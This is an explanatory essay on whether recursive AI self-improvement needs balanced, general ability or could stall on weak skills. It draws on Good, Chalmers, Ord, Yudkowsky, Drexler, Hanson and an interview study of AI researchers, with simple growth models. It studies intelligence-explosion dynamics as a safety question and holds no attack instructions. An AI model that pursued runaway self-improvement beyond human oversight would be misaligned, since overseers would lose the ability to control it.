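# Can an intelligence explosion stall by improving only some capabilities? Uneven self-improvement and the case for general intelligence

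## What is an intelligence explosion, and how could one be unbalanced?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps make better AI, the better AI contributes more to the next round, and progress keeps accelerating. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement, whether AI plays a minor role in helping human researchers or fully automates AI research. It need not lead to an explosion, because it may only speed up research by some multiple or for a short time.

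*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the mechanism into two parts. As AI systems become better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce then produces AI systems that enlarge it again. Older technologies have had similar loops. For example, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips.

An AI system has many abilities, and they improve at different speeds, though writers on intelligence explosions often treat intelligence as a single quantity. It is an open question whether an intelligence explosion could happen if only a few of those abilities improved quickly while the rest lagged.

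### Good's argument

The best-known version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
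4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first step of Good's argument assumes that the machine is superior at everything, but the third step uses only its superiority at designing machines. Good therefore didn't need to consider whether a machine could be superb at designing AI and bad at much else.

Good's earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), had a weaker requirement: the machine only had to be "good enough" to work on the design of a better one. Yet he still expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines once the explosion began. He did not explain how such a narrow ability would lead to such broad ones. The 1965 paper hints that design might draw on wider abilities. Good expected the machine to need a strong command of ordinary language, partly so that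 an instructor could teach it quickly, and he thought natural language might be essential to scientific imagination.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later restated the argument as numbered premises so that critics could see which one they had to reject. He considered its most crucial assumption to be the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because the gains shrink. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields a 5 per cent increase in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. Even if this continued for ever, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. The thesis could also fail because a more intelligent system need not be a better designer.

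### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, offer a simple test for any feedback loop, which is to count how many times the output doubles when the total input to date doubles. If it doubles more than once, growth speeds up, because the extra output is more than enough to supply the next, larger round of input. Their historical example is the human population. More people grew more food and also thought of better ways to farm, so each doubling came sooner than the last. The rise from 200 million to 400 million took about 1,100 years, and the rise from 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion took about 60.

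Diminishing returns work against acceleration because each improvement takes more research effort than the last. Researchers can find a given idea only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists two easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicate text from training data and better balancing model size with the amount of data.

Economists express such relations as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input. If a one per cent increase in researchers raises the number of discoveries by half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5.

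The simplest model of the whole loop has one variable. Let *y* stand for the level of AI technology and *t* for time in years:

dy/dt = y^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which *y* rises, and the exponent 1 − β is the elasticity of that speed with respect to *y*. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, y^(−β). As the technology improves, growth therefore slows if β is positive and speeds up if β is negative. The table starts each case at *y* = 1.

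| β | Yearly growth rate at y = 1, 4 and 16 | Years from 1 to 4, 4 to 16, 16 to 64 | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 100%, 50%, 25% | 2, 4, 8 | Growth continues, but its rate falls |
| 0 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.39, 1.39, 1.39 | Exponential growth |
| −½ | 100%, 200%, 400% | 1, ½, ¼ | Infinite after two years |

In the last row, the waits of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than two years, so *y* passes every finite level before the second year is over.

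In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) sort feedback loops in the same way, by whether the total elasticity is below, equal to or above one. If it is above one, progress keeps accelerating even when compute (the available processing power) and the number of human researchers stay fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They report that in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below one and steady progress has required ever more research effort.

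AI research could differ because its product can do the research. The philosopher Toby Ord derives the effect from a standard model of economic growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). β is higher if ideas become harder to find and lower if AI supplies extra research labour. Suppose this difficulty alone would put β at 0.4, but a one per cent improvement in AI supplies one per cent more research labour, which speeds up discovery by 0.6 per cent. Then β is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and a process that would have faded accelerates instead.

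### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the one-variable equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this result is specific to that formula. If dy/dt = y log y, the logarithm of *y* grows exponentially, so the level of technology eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date.

Formulas of this kind are a narrow class when improvement is continuous. Real feedback comes in steps, because a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before that system can help with its successor. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the "generation time". With time measured in years, dy/dt = y² reaches infinity after one year from a starting level of 1. If the gains arrive only once a year, so that each year adds y² to *y*, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. This growth is enormous, but *y*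 remains finite after any number of yearly steps.

In the opposite case, each trip adds a single unit to *y*, but successive trips take 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on. Infinitely many trips fit into two years, so *y* goes to infinity in that time although no single step is large. Growth therefore reaches infinity in finite time if and only if generation times shrink so fast that their sum stays finite, and the gains add up without limit. Trips of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows forever. If the generation time has any lower limit, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in finite time, and Ord regards this as the default for an explosion of that strength.

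Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. Improving pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a large body of data, takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the software through which a model plans and uses tools, can take seconds. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains if the slower parts don't improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate model, in which the length of the development cycle limits amplification once research output is high.

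Ord finds it plausible that growth would first rise from its human pace towards a much faster exponential, as machines take over the work and generation times fall, and then level off near some ceiling. This could still be dangerously fast. A tenfold speed-up, even with no change in the shape of the curve, would put a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

### Why one number for intelligence is not enough

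All these results concern *y*, which in many recent models measures computational efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. Ord points out that growth in this quantity is really a labour explosion, in which AI of the same ability does more and more work. Tadepalli objects that the usual way of counting such labour implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

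A measure of ability called the time horizon looks more promising. An AI with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its original data that the time horizon of the most capable AIs doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The result depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

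Ord raises the deeper difficulty that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, which are mostly routine professional computer work. A broader measure of its abilities could still be finite, because the system might be unable to keep learning after training, learn from few examples or produce original ideas.

Chalmers had dealt with this problem by replacing intelligence in the argument with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G can build systems with even more. His candidate for G is programming ability. H is whatever capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science or bring about world peace. H explodes along with G only if the two are suitably correlated, and Chalmers warned that correlations found among human abilities may not hold in machines. A one-variable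 model assumes that G and H are the same, so it cannot show one rising without the other.

Researchers call an AI jagged, or spiky, when it does well on some tasks and poorly on others that look no harder to people. One current cause is that computers can check some kinds of work but not others. Much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems that a program can mark. Ord suggests that performance may level off on work that a program cannot mark. AI research includes both kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making trained models run efficiently, where checking an improvement takes few resources, than with designing new model architectures, where it takes many.

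### Three outcomes of uneven improvement

Suppose AI becomes excellent at writing and speeding up code, but its judgement about which experiments to run improves slowly. Assume everything else about the self-improvement loop is favourable.

The self-improvement loop stalls when an ability it needs improves slowly. If research needs good judgement at every stage, faster coding soon makes little difference. Judgement becomes the bottleneck, and progress slows to the pace at which judgement improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. The claim that self-improvement needs fairly uniform ability depends on stalls being common and hard to escape.

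**The loop can continue and produce a lopsided result** when the weak abilities lie outside AI research. A system may need no skill at negotiation to design its successor, so a long line of successors could become far better researchers but hardly better negotiators. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities enter the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms, though the broad ones may benefit later.

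**The loop raises the weak abilities too.** Automated researchers might discover how to train the judgement they lack, or progress in one field might make progress in another easier. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation predicting that robotics may lag at first, but that automated AI engineers will remove whatever still prevents the automation of everything else. This assumes that skill at AI research is enough to fix any other weakness, including those that take physical experiments or scarce data to fix.

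A single process could pass through all of these. It might stall on judgement, restart once someone finds a way to train judgement, and still leave negotiation far behind. We could not tell from a steep early curve which outcome lay ahead, because, as Ord shows, the returns over a finite period cannot establish whether growth will continue to explode. It would be more useful to know how much AI research depends on the weak ability, and how far that ability improves when others do.

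## Why think that self-improvement needs general intelligence?

The case that sustained self-improvement needs balanced ability runs as follows:

1. AI research draws on many skills, such as writing code, choosing experiments, interpreting results and thinking of new approaches.
2. A serious weakness in any one of these skills limits what the research as a whole can achieve.
3. A system can improve a skill only if it is already competent enough to do useful work on it and to judge whether the result is better.
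4. A system with uneven abilities will therefore improve where it is strong, use up the gains available there, and stall.

If the argument works, it shows that a system needs fairly even ability across the skills of AI research. To show that the system also needs general intelligence, the ability to learn a very wide range of tasks, the argument must also establish that AI research draws on so many skills that a system with all of them could do most other intellectual work.

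### A startup founder's version of the argument

The clearest recent argument that self-improvement needs general intelligence comes from Participant 23, a startup founder in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The founder spoke of "model spikiness", meaning that models are strong in some fields, such as mathematics, and weak in others, such as creative writing. The founder thought a decrease in spikiness might be a sign that rapid acceleration had become more likely, because models with uniform ability could improve themselves in every necessary respect at once, instead of "getting stuck in domains where they lack competence" (the researchers' paraphrase).

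Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through published work on self-improvement and related subjects, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or nonprofits. The sample was not random, and only one researcher sorted the answers into themes, so nobody checked whether a second would have sorted them the same way.

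The founder's remark was one participant's view, reported in a list of milestones that participants suggested. The interviewers had no standard question about spikiness, so the study does not show how many of the other 24 would have agreed. Participant 2, a scientist at a leading AI company, said instead that recursive self-improvement "just feels like it improves all capabilities across the board". On that view, an even spread of capabilities results from self-improvement and need not exist at the start.

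### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The belief that self-improvement needs general intelligence is much older than today's unevenly capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) discusses "seed AI", his term for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Yudkowsky treated general intelligence as a prerequisite, because a seed AI would gain little from working on itself until it had some intelligence to apply. He spent most of the paper on how to build that intelligence.

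Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as a system of specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body. Without a heart, the whole body stops working rather than just becoming less efficient. Anyone redesigning such a system has to understand how each part serves the whole, which a weak AI could not do. At first it could improve only small parts of itself, and only where its programmers supplied a simple, clear measure of success.

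He described four stages through which an AI's work on itself might pass:

- The AI has a few fixed routines. It applies them wherever they fit, and then it has nothing left to do.
- The AI searches for improvements. More computing power finds more of them, but the cost grows exponentially while the gains grow only linearly.
- The AI can program well enough to have many possible improvements in view at any time. Only its programmers, however, can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement.
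- The AI's own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement.

An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster without changing what they do, is at the first stage. Running one on its own code produces a faster compiler that makes the same optimisations, so running it again gains nothing. This is the simplest case of a narrow skill running out of improvements to make. Open-ended self-improvement lies beyond all four stages because each round has to reveal enough new improvements to support the next.

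Yudkowsky thought that an AI's abilities could rise unevenly. He compared human programmers to blind painters, because people have no sense for code like the one they have for shapes and colours. An AI with such a sense might program better than people well before it matched their general intelligence. He conceded that "in theory, general cognition might not be required", because evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself, though it took a very long time. He recommended general intelligence as the best strategy for starting self-improvement, but did not claim to have proved it necessary.

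### How well do the premises hold?

Most AI researchers would probably accept that their work takes more than one skill. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. This only weakly supports the claim that research needs *many* skills, since it distinguishes just two. A system that could both choose experiments and run them well might have nearly everything it needed to do research.

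How much one weak skill limits self-improvement depends on whether stronger skills can substitute for it. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the pessimistic case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This assumes that nothing can replace the slow part. An AI with poor judgement about experiments could partly compensate by running many more of them, if it had enough computing power, and the results of formal models of bottlenecks depend on how much substitution is possible. People could also supply the missing judgement, as they do now, but research would then move at their pace. Participant 12, a professor, expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove people from the process.

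A skill that can be used to improve itself can still be limited by something else. Chalmers heard an example from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching. Good's reasoning would then seem to imply an explosion in teaching. One reason to doubt this is that better teaching does not enlarge the pupils' brains, whose limits may cause diminishing returns.

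Some people who otherwise expect fast progress agree that a system must be able to judge its own work. Participant 1, a scientist at a leading AI company, thought that self-improvement would take off only above a "bootstrapping level", and that one requirement was for a model to evaluate and rank its own answers. Two participants thought that judgement was also the hard part of having research ideas, because AI can easily produce many ideas but someone has to pick out the good ones. Participant 17, a PhD student, added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. The student also said that AI models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional.

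As it stands, though, the premise is too strong. The people who built AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not play Go nearly as well as the program. They didn't need to, because the rules of the game settle who has won. To improve, a system needs reliable judgements of its work, but these can come from outside the system. The premise is therefore most plausible for skills where outside judgements are late, expensive or unavailable. A test can show within seconds whether a change has sped up a piece of code, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good one, and Participant 17 doubted that anyone could recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance.

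Even if each premise holds to some degree, the gains need not run out soon. Chalmers considered the worry that a system improving itself in small steps would get stuck at a design that no small change could improve. He thought this less likely because intelligent systems can vary in so many ways, which leaves many possible paths to improvement. A designer can also leap to a very different design if it looks promising. Having many paths helps uneven systems, since they may find a way round a path blocked by one weak skill. Leaps help them less, because recognising a promising but distant design takes judgement, which they may lack.

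### When the self-amplifying ability and the others come apart

Chalmers's distinction between a self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about makes it possible to say more exactly which abilities have to rise together. For any system, let G′ be the highest level of G that it can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying if people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G in all the systems that follow. Each generation then multiplies G by at least some fixed factor δ, which is greater than one. Starting from the human level G₀, after *n* generations:

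G ≥ δⁿ × G₀

If each generation has 10 per cent more G than the last, δ is 1.1 and G will have grown a hundredfold after 49 generations.

The condition on H is much weaker. Chalmers requires only that G "loosely tracks" H, which means that for any level of H, however high, there is a level of G that guarantees it. In one of his examples, H grows a hundredfold only when G has grown a thousandfold. With δ at 1.1, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if H grew as fast as G, so H still explodes, but later.

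Loose tracking allows H to lag arbitrarily far behind G. Suppose H rises by one unit whenever G grows tenfold. This satisfies the definition, because H eventually passes every level, yet a millionfold increase in G would add only six units to H. An explosion in programming ability could therefore be enormous before people noticed much change in the abilities they cared about.

The effect of a complete break between G and H depends on whether G needs H:

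| Relation between G and H | What happens to G | What happens to H |
|---|---|---|
| A large enough rise in G always raises H | Explodes | Explodes, perhaps much later |
| H does not follow G, and G does not need H | Explodes | Stays behind |
| H does not follow G, and G needs H | Stalls | Stays behind |

Chalmers calls the situation in the middle row a correlation obstacle. The result would be a lopsided intelligence, but self-improvement itself would not stop.

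The case for balance corresponds to the bottom row. Chalmers allows for this kind of dependence when he says that G and H may be "jointly self-amplifying", so that high levels of both lead to significantly higher levels of each. If AI research works this way, programming ability is not self-amplifying on its own, and only appears to be while the other ability is good enough.

Chalmers also describes how H could catch up. A system might be able to create another system with an ability it lacks itself, as when a poor negotiator designs a good one. He expects skill at design to correlate more strongly with the capacity to create systems that have H than with H itself. This correlation only has to hold within some type of system that can keep producing more of its own type. He says the extent of such correlations is an open question, but suspects there are enough of them to make any explosion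 an interesting one. In the bottom row, this helps only if a system can give a successor the missing ability without needing that ability to do so.

### Is there a general ability to amplify?

Some critics think the whole discussion rests on a mistake because general intelligence does not exist. The AI researcher François Chollet made this objection in a widely read essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his description of the theory he was attacking, which starts with a seed AI whose general problem-solving abilities are slightly better than a human's. Chollet denied that any system could have such general abilities. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reprinted, he appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving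 method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

Chollet argued instead that intelligence depends on its situation. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes a brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thought that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence. If so, an AI that improved only its own "brain" would soon gain little from further improvement. This is another version of the claim that one neglected part limits the whole system. Chalmers, answering other critics who stressed the body and culture, argued that designers could supply these too, by giving an AI a robotic body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems.

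Defenders of general intelligence usually answer the objection by comparing people with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large, yet people have learned to farm, prove theorems and send probes to other planets, although evolution didn't prepare them specifically for any of these. Some set of abilities must therefore be useful across a huge range of fields. People are not perfectly general, since they learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, even though calculus is objectively the easier task. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a method that does better on every possible problem, including problems without any pattern, but the problems that people and AI systems face share a great deal of structure.

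Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) makes the similarly modest claim that arguments for an intelligence explosion require intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that other concepts do. This seems enough to answer the charge that general intelligence is a meaningless idea. Culture explains part of the gap between people and chimpanzees, as Chollet would expect, but chimpanzees raised among people still do not learn calculus. However, this comparison does not show that the abilities that occur together in people also occur together in machines.

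Chollet's objection also partly supports and partly weakens the case for balance. If there is no general ability to amplify, no single improvement will raise every skill, and AI will probably have to improve its skills one by one, which makes uneven progress more likely. But human researchers already improve AI, so if people lack general intelligence, AI research cannot require it.

Thorstad instead accepts the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument and asks defenders of an intelligence explosion which quantity they expect to grow. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Defenders who accept that figure have to explain why gains in this kind of intelligence should bring proportionate gains in the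 ability to design AI. Otherwise, they need another measure, and Thorstad knows of no plausible one that shows consistent exponential growth.

Thorstad makes the same point against Chalmers, who argued that small differences in design ability can have large effects. Chalmers's example was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this confuses intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. If Thorstad is right, high general intelligence is not enough to make a good designer of AI. But the example doesn't show that a good designer could do without general intelligence, because Turing had plenty of it.

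*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* challenges the common assumption that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. On its view, even an outstanding AI may fail at tasks that look obvious to people, and excellent results on one kind of task do not guarantee ability at others. Evidence that a model's abilities are uneven is therefore hard to interpret. We cannot conclude that a model would be bad at AI research because it is weak at creative writing, or good at it because it is brilliant at mathematics.

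### How few skills might AI research need?

The case for balance is much weaker if a modest range of skills is enough for AI research. Participant 1 came close to saying this, arguing that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development) and would become superhuman at it with a little more work. Seventeen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed described a similar progression, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries.

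Participant 13, a professor, explained how a narrow system might improve itself. Much of AI research is choosing settings, such as how to train a model and how to run it afterwards. The professor described automated research as an enormous search through these choices, with a feedback loop in which the system keeps improving its own performance. The professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, given enough computing power. Such a search needs a way to measure performance, but it does not obviously need skill at negotiation or knowledge of history.

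The people who build AI are specialists too. Participant 4, a scientist at a leading AI company, said that such companies have far less expertise in every other field than they have in AI. This suggests that AI research does not require expertise in other fields. It is weaker evidence on whether AI research requires general intelligence, because these specialists also have the ordinary human ability to learn almost anything, and nobody can observe how well they would do research without it.

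Chalmers accepted that self-improvement could in principle begin with a system far below the human level overall, if it could design a better system. He did not think it obvious that any such system would exist, since humans are the clearest example of an intelligence able to build a greater one. He also thought that the best path to intelligence might be through general intelligence.

A narrow system might also be enough for some kinds of AI research but not others. Participant 17 doubted that the language models of 2025 could produce groundbreaking ideas, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of pretraining models within a year or two. A system that is improving a known method has a clear target, but to invent a new approach it may have to decide what is worth pursuing. A system with a modest range of skills could then improve itself a great deal before the lack of a new approach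 slowed it down.

Participants 1 and 23 disagree less than it first appears. Both think that a model must be competent in certain respects before it can improve itself, and Participant 1 explicitly includes the ability to judge its own answers. They disagree about how many other abilities it needs. The answer depends largely on whether judging AI research is a narrow skill that a model can learn through practice, or whether it draws on a broad understanding of the world.

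Participant 21, a researcher at a large technology company, suggested testing how well models evaluate research ideas, especially in areas whose papers were not in their training data. If models that learn to judge ideas in one area can also judge them in another, a modest range of skills may be enough for self-improvement. If they need separate training for each area, even the ability to do AI research is a collection of skills, and some could fall behind the rest.

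## Could many specialised systems supply the generality between them?

No single person can do everything that AI research requires. Few people, for example, can both design chips and invent training methods. A critic of the case for balance can therefore accept that AI research needs many skills, and that a serious lack of any one would hold it back, but deny that one system has to have them all. A large collection of specialised systems might supply them together.

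### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) developed this idea as an alternative to the single self-improving machine that Good and Yudkowsky had imagined. He called his model comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a document or searching for a better neural network design.

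Drexler argues that AI research consists of many technical tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips. The tasks are only loosely connected, and "none requires universal competence". A system that does one of them well gains little from being able to do the rest.

The generality comes from one service that makes new services. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of services that can produce whatever new service a client asks for is generally intelligent by this definition, even if no part of it is.

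AlphaGo's designers built a system with a skill they lacked. This is the usual arrangement in Drexler's model, because a development service puts each new capability into a separate system and remains unchanged.

### One cycle of improvement

Drexler lists the services that would help make a new one. Suppose the existing services write excellent code but choose experiments badly, and a client asks for a service that predicts which experiments are worth running.

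1. A consulting service interprets the request and asks the client to clarify it, for example by saying what makes an experiment worthwhile.
2. Design services propose ways to build the predictor, and call on narrower services for technical knowledge.
3. Other services build, train and optimise it.
4. Critics look for faults, sometimes in contests where one team attacks the design and another defends it.
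5. Testing services try the predictor before release. Monitoring services then watch it in use and collect feedback for the next version.
6. The predictor joins the collection, and other services can use it.

The last step makes the process recursive. The services that design and train AI systems also choose experiments, so the predictor helps to improve them, and they can then build a better predictor. The collection of systems gets better at improving itself without any single system rewriting itself.

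Drexler places most applications outside the self-improvement loop. Better algorithms, architectures and training methods speed up the next round of research, while a better customer service system does not. A collection of services could therefore have many weak applications without stalling.

The model does not show that the services inside the loop will all improve in time. Drexler argues that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks step by step, so AI will also automate the tasks people still do in AI research. He presents the first claim as a hypothesis, and it assumes that no skill stays out of AI's reach. His model also doesn't specify the order or speed of automation. If AI took twenty years longer to learn to choose experiments than to write code, the model could still be correct, but the explosion might be delayed.

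Drexler himself expected some skills to lag. By 2017, programs could search for good training settings and network designs, but people had to define the range of options. He thought defining new ranges to search, inventing fundamentally new methods and deciding which tasks to set would depend on human insight "for some time to come". These skills are close to the likely bottlenecks described in the case for balance.

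### Hanson's many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson also expects general ability to come from many parts, but he argues from the history of innovation. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, an event they called "foom". MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes these tools form a circle, in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, all of them can improve quickly together. Hanson called these episodes "storms" and thought they usually ended quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that were large and long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

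Hanson's main example of a disappointing storm was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team had remarkable foresight, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

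Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak. He considered the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its work or changes its structure to be a crucial factor. Engelbart's tools helped his programmers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could change the system that does its thinking.

Hanson doubts that there is any one thing in such a system to change. He regards intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks, and thinks most of these tasks use many separate mental modules. He has compared a general theory of intelligence to a general theory of "betterness", which might exist but would probably not be very powerful, since things get better in so many different ways. The comparison assumes that mental tasks have as little in common as making good tea and making good cars. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a self-described exploratory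 blog post, frames the disagreement more neutrally. It calls general intelligence compact if there is a universal method for solving real-world problems that is not just a bundle of narrow methods. One discovery could then raise many abilities at once, whereas otherwise a system has to improve them more or less separately.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later version of Hanson's argument, which gives fifteen reasons to doubt a "local" explosion. In a local explosion, a small team and its AI start with a tiny share of the world's resources and overtake everyone else within days to months. Hanson argues that in sixty years of AI research, the overall architecture of systems had made only a modest difference to their performance. He likens brains to cities and economies, where the general plan matters less than "a mass of capable detail".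 The list is more useful as a statement of his position than as evidence for it. One reader complained that the works Hanson cited made a much weaker case than his summary suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

There is better evidence for Hanson's view of how innovation happens. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that he bases it partly on the economic literature, which finds that most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional larger one. AI research seems to fit this pattern. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen to about a third each year over the last decade. It attributes this largely to many small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's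 language models.

However, small innovations don't have to come from many organisations. Engelbart's team was too small to have thousands of insights, but a company with millions of AI researchers might not be. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The work was enormously detailed, though little of it had to be new. Hanson's argument gives good reason to expect that broad ability will take many separate improvements, but weaker reason to think that one company couldn't make them all. It also doesn't settle whether the world economy as a whole could have an intelligence explosion.

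### Collectives of agents

Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might progress from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level, to superintelligence, which they informally describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss four routes, which can operate at the same time: scaling up AGI, new approaches to AI, recursive improvement, and large collectives of agents. The collective route follows naturally from their definition, because a large organisation can already do things that none of its members could do alone.

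Such collectives may soon be affordable. The report estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. If this continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion times as much AI work as they can today. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, the computing cost of a given job would fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The report stresses that these trends may not last.

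This route supports Drexler less than it first seems to, because it starts with agents that already have general ability. If one of them fails at its part of a project, another can learn the job. But when a narrow system faces an unfamiliar problem, there may be no other system that can take over, unless the collection can build one.

The boundary between narrow and general systems is also less clear than the term "specialised services" implies. Drexler expected that developers would build separate systems for translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, or at least that they easily could. Today, one language model can translate, write code and prove theorems. Drexler also pointed out that a system with a narrow task may need very broad knowledge. An excellent translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, because people write about all of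 them. If choosing experiments is similar, a service that specialises in it may need much of the breadth that the division of labour was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Dividing and checking the work

Dividing a project, assigning its parts, combining the results and checking them are skills too. A collective could be excellent at every technical task and still fail because it coordinates them badly.

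Drexler treats coordination as one more service. Software engineers already build complex services from simpler ones, and some components only coordinate others. Each component has a defined interface, which specifies the requests it accepts and what it returns. A coordinator can therefore use the component without access to its inner workings.

Interfaces between specialised systems are most useful when they stay the same, but research often changes them. A new training method might work best with a different network architecture, make the old benchmarks useless and require different chips. A coordinator that understood only the interfaces might give each team a task that made sense under the old plan, without noticing that the plan was obsolete. Directors of human laboratories manage specialists whose work they could not do themselves, so coordination doesn't require mastery of every field,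 though it may well require enough general understanding to recognise which specialist to believe.

Adding specialists lets a collective attempt larger projects, but it needs better checking to finish them. Suppose a project has 200 parts, a fault in any one of them ruins the whole, and specialists get each part right 99 per cent of the time. If the faults are independent, the project succeeds only about 13 per cent of the time. A checker that finds and repairs nine faults in ten raises this to about 82 per cent. With the same checker and 2,000 parts, the success rate falls back to about 14 per cent.

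Some fields have excellent tools for checking results. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has constructed a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. They also report that AI has produced hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. No program can similarly confirm that a new direction in AI research is promising.

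### Does the whole system still need balance?

Specialised systems can divide the labour, so no single mind needs every skill that self-improvement requires. People still disagree about how balanced the skills of the whole system must be.

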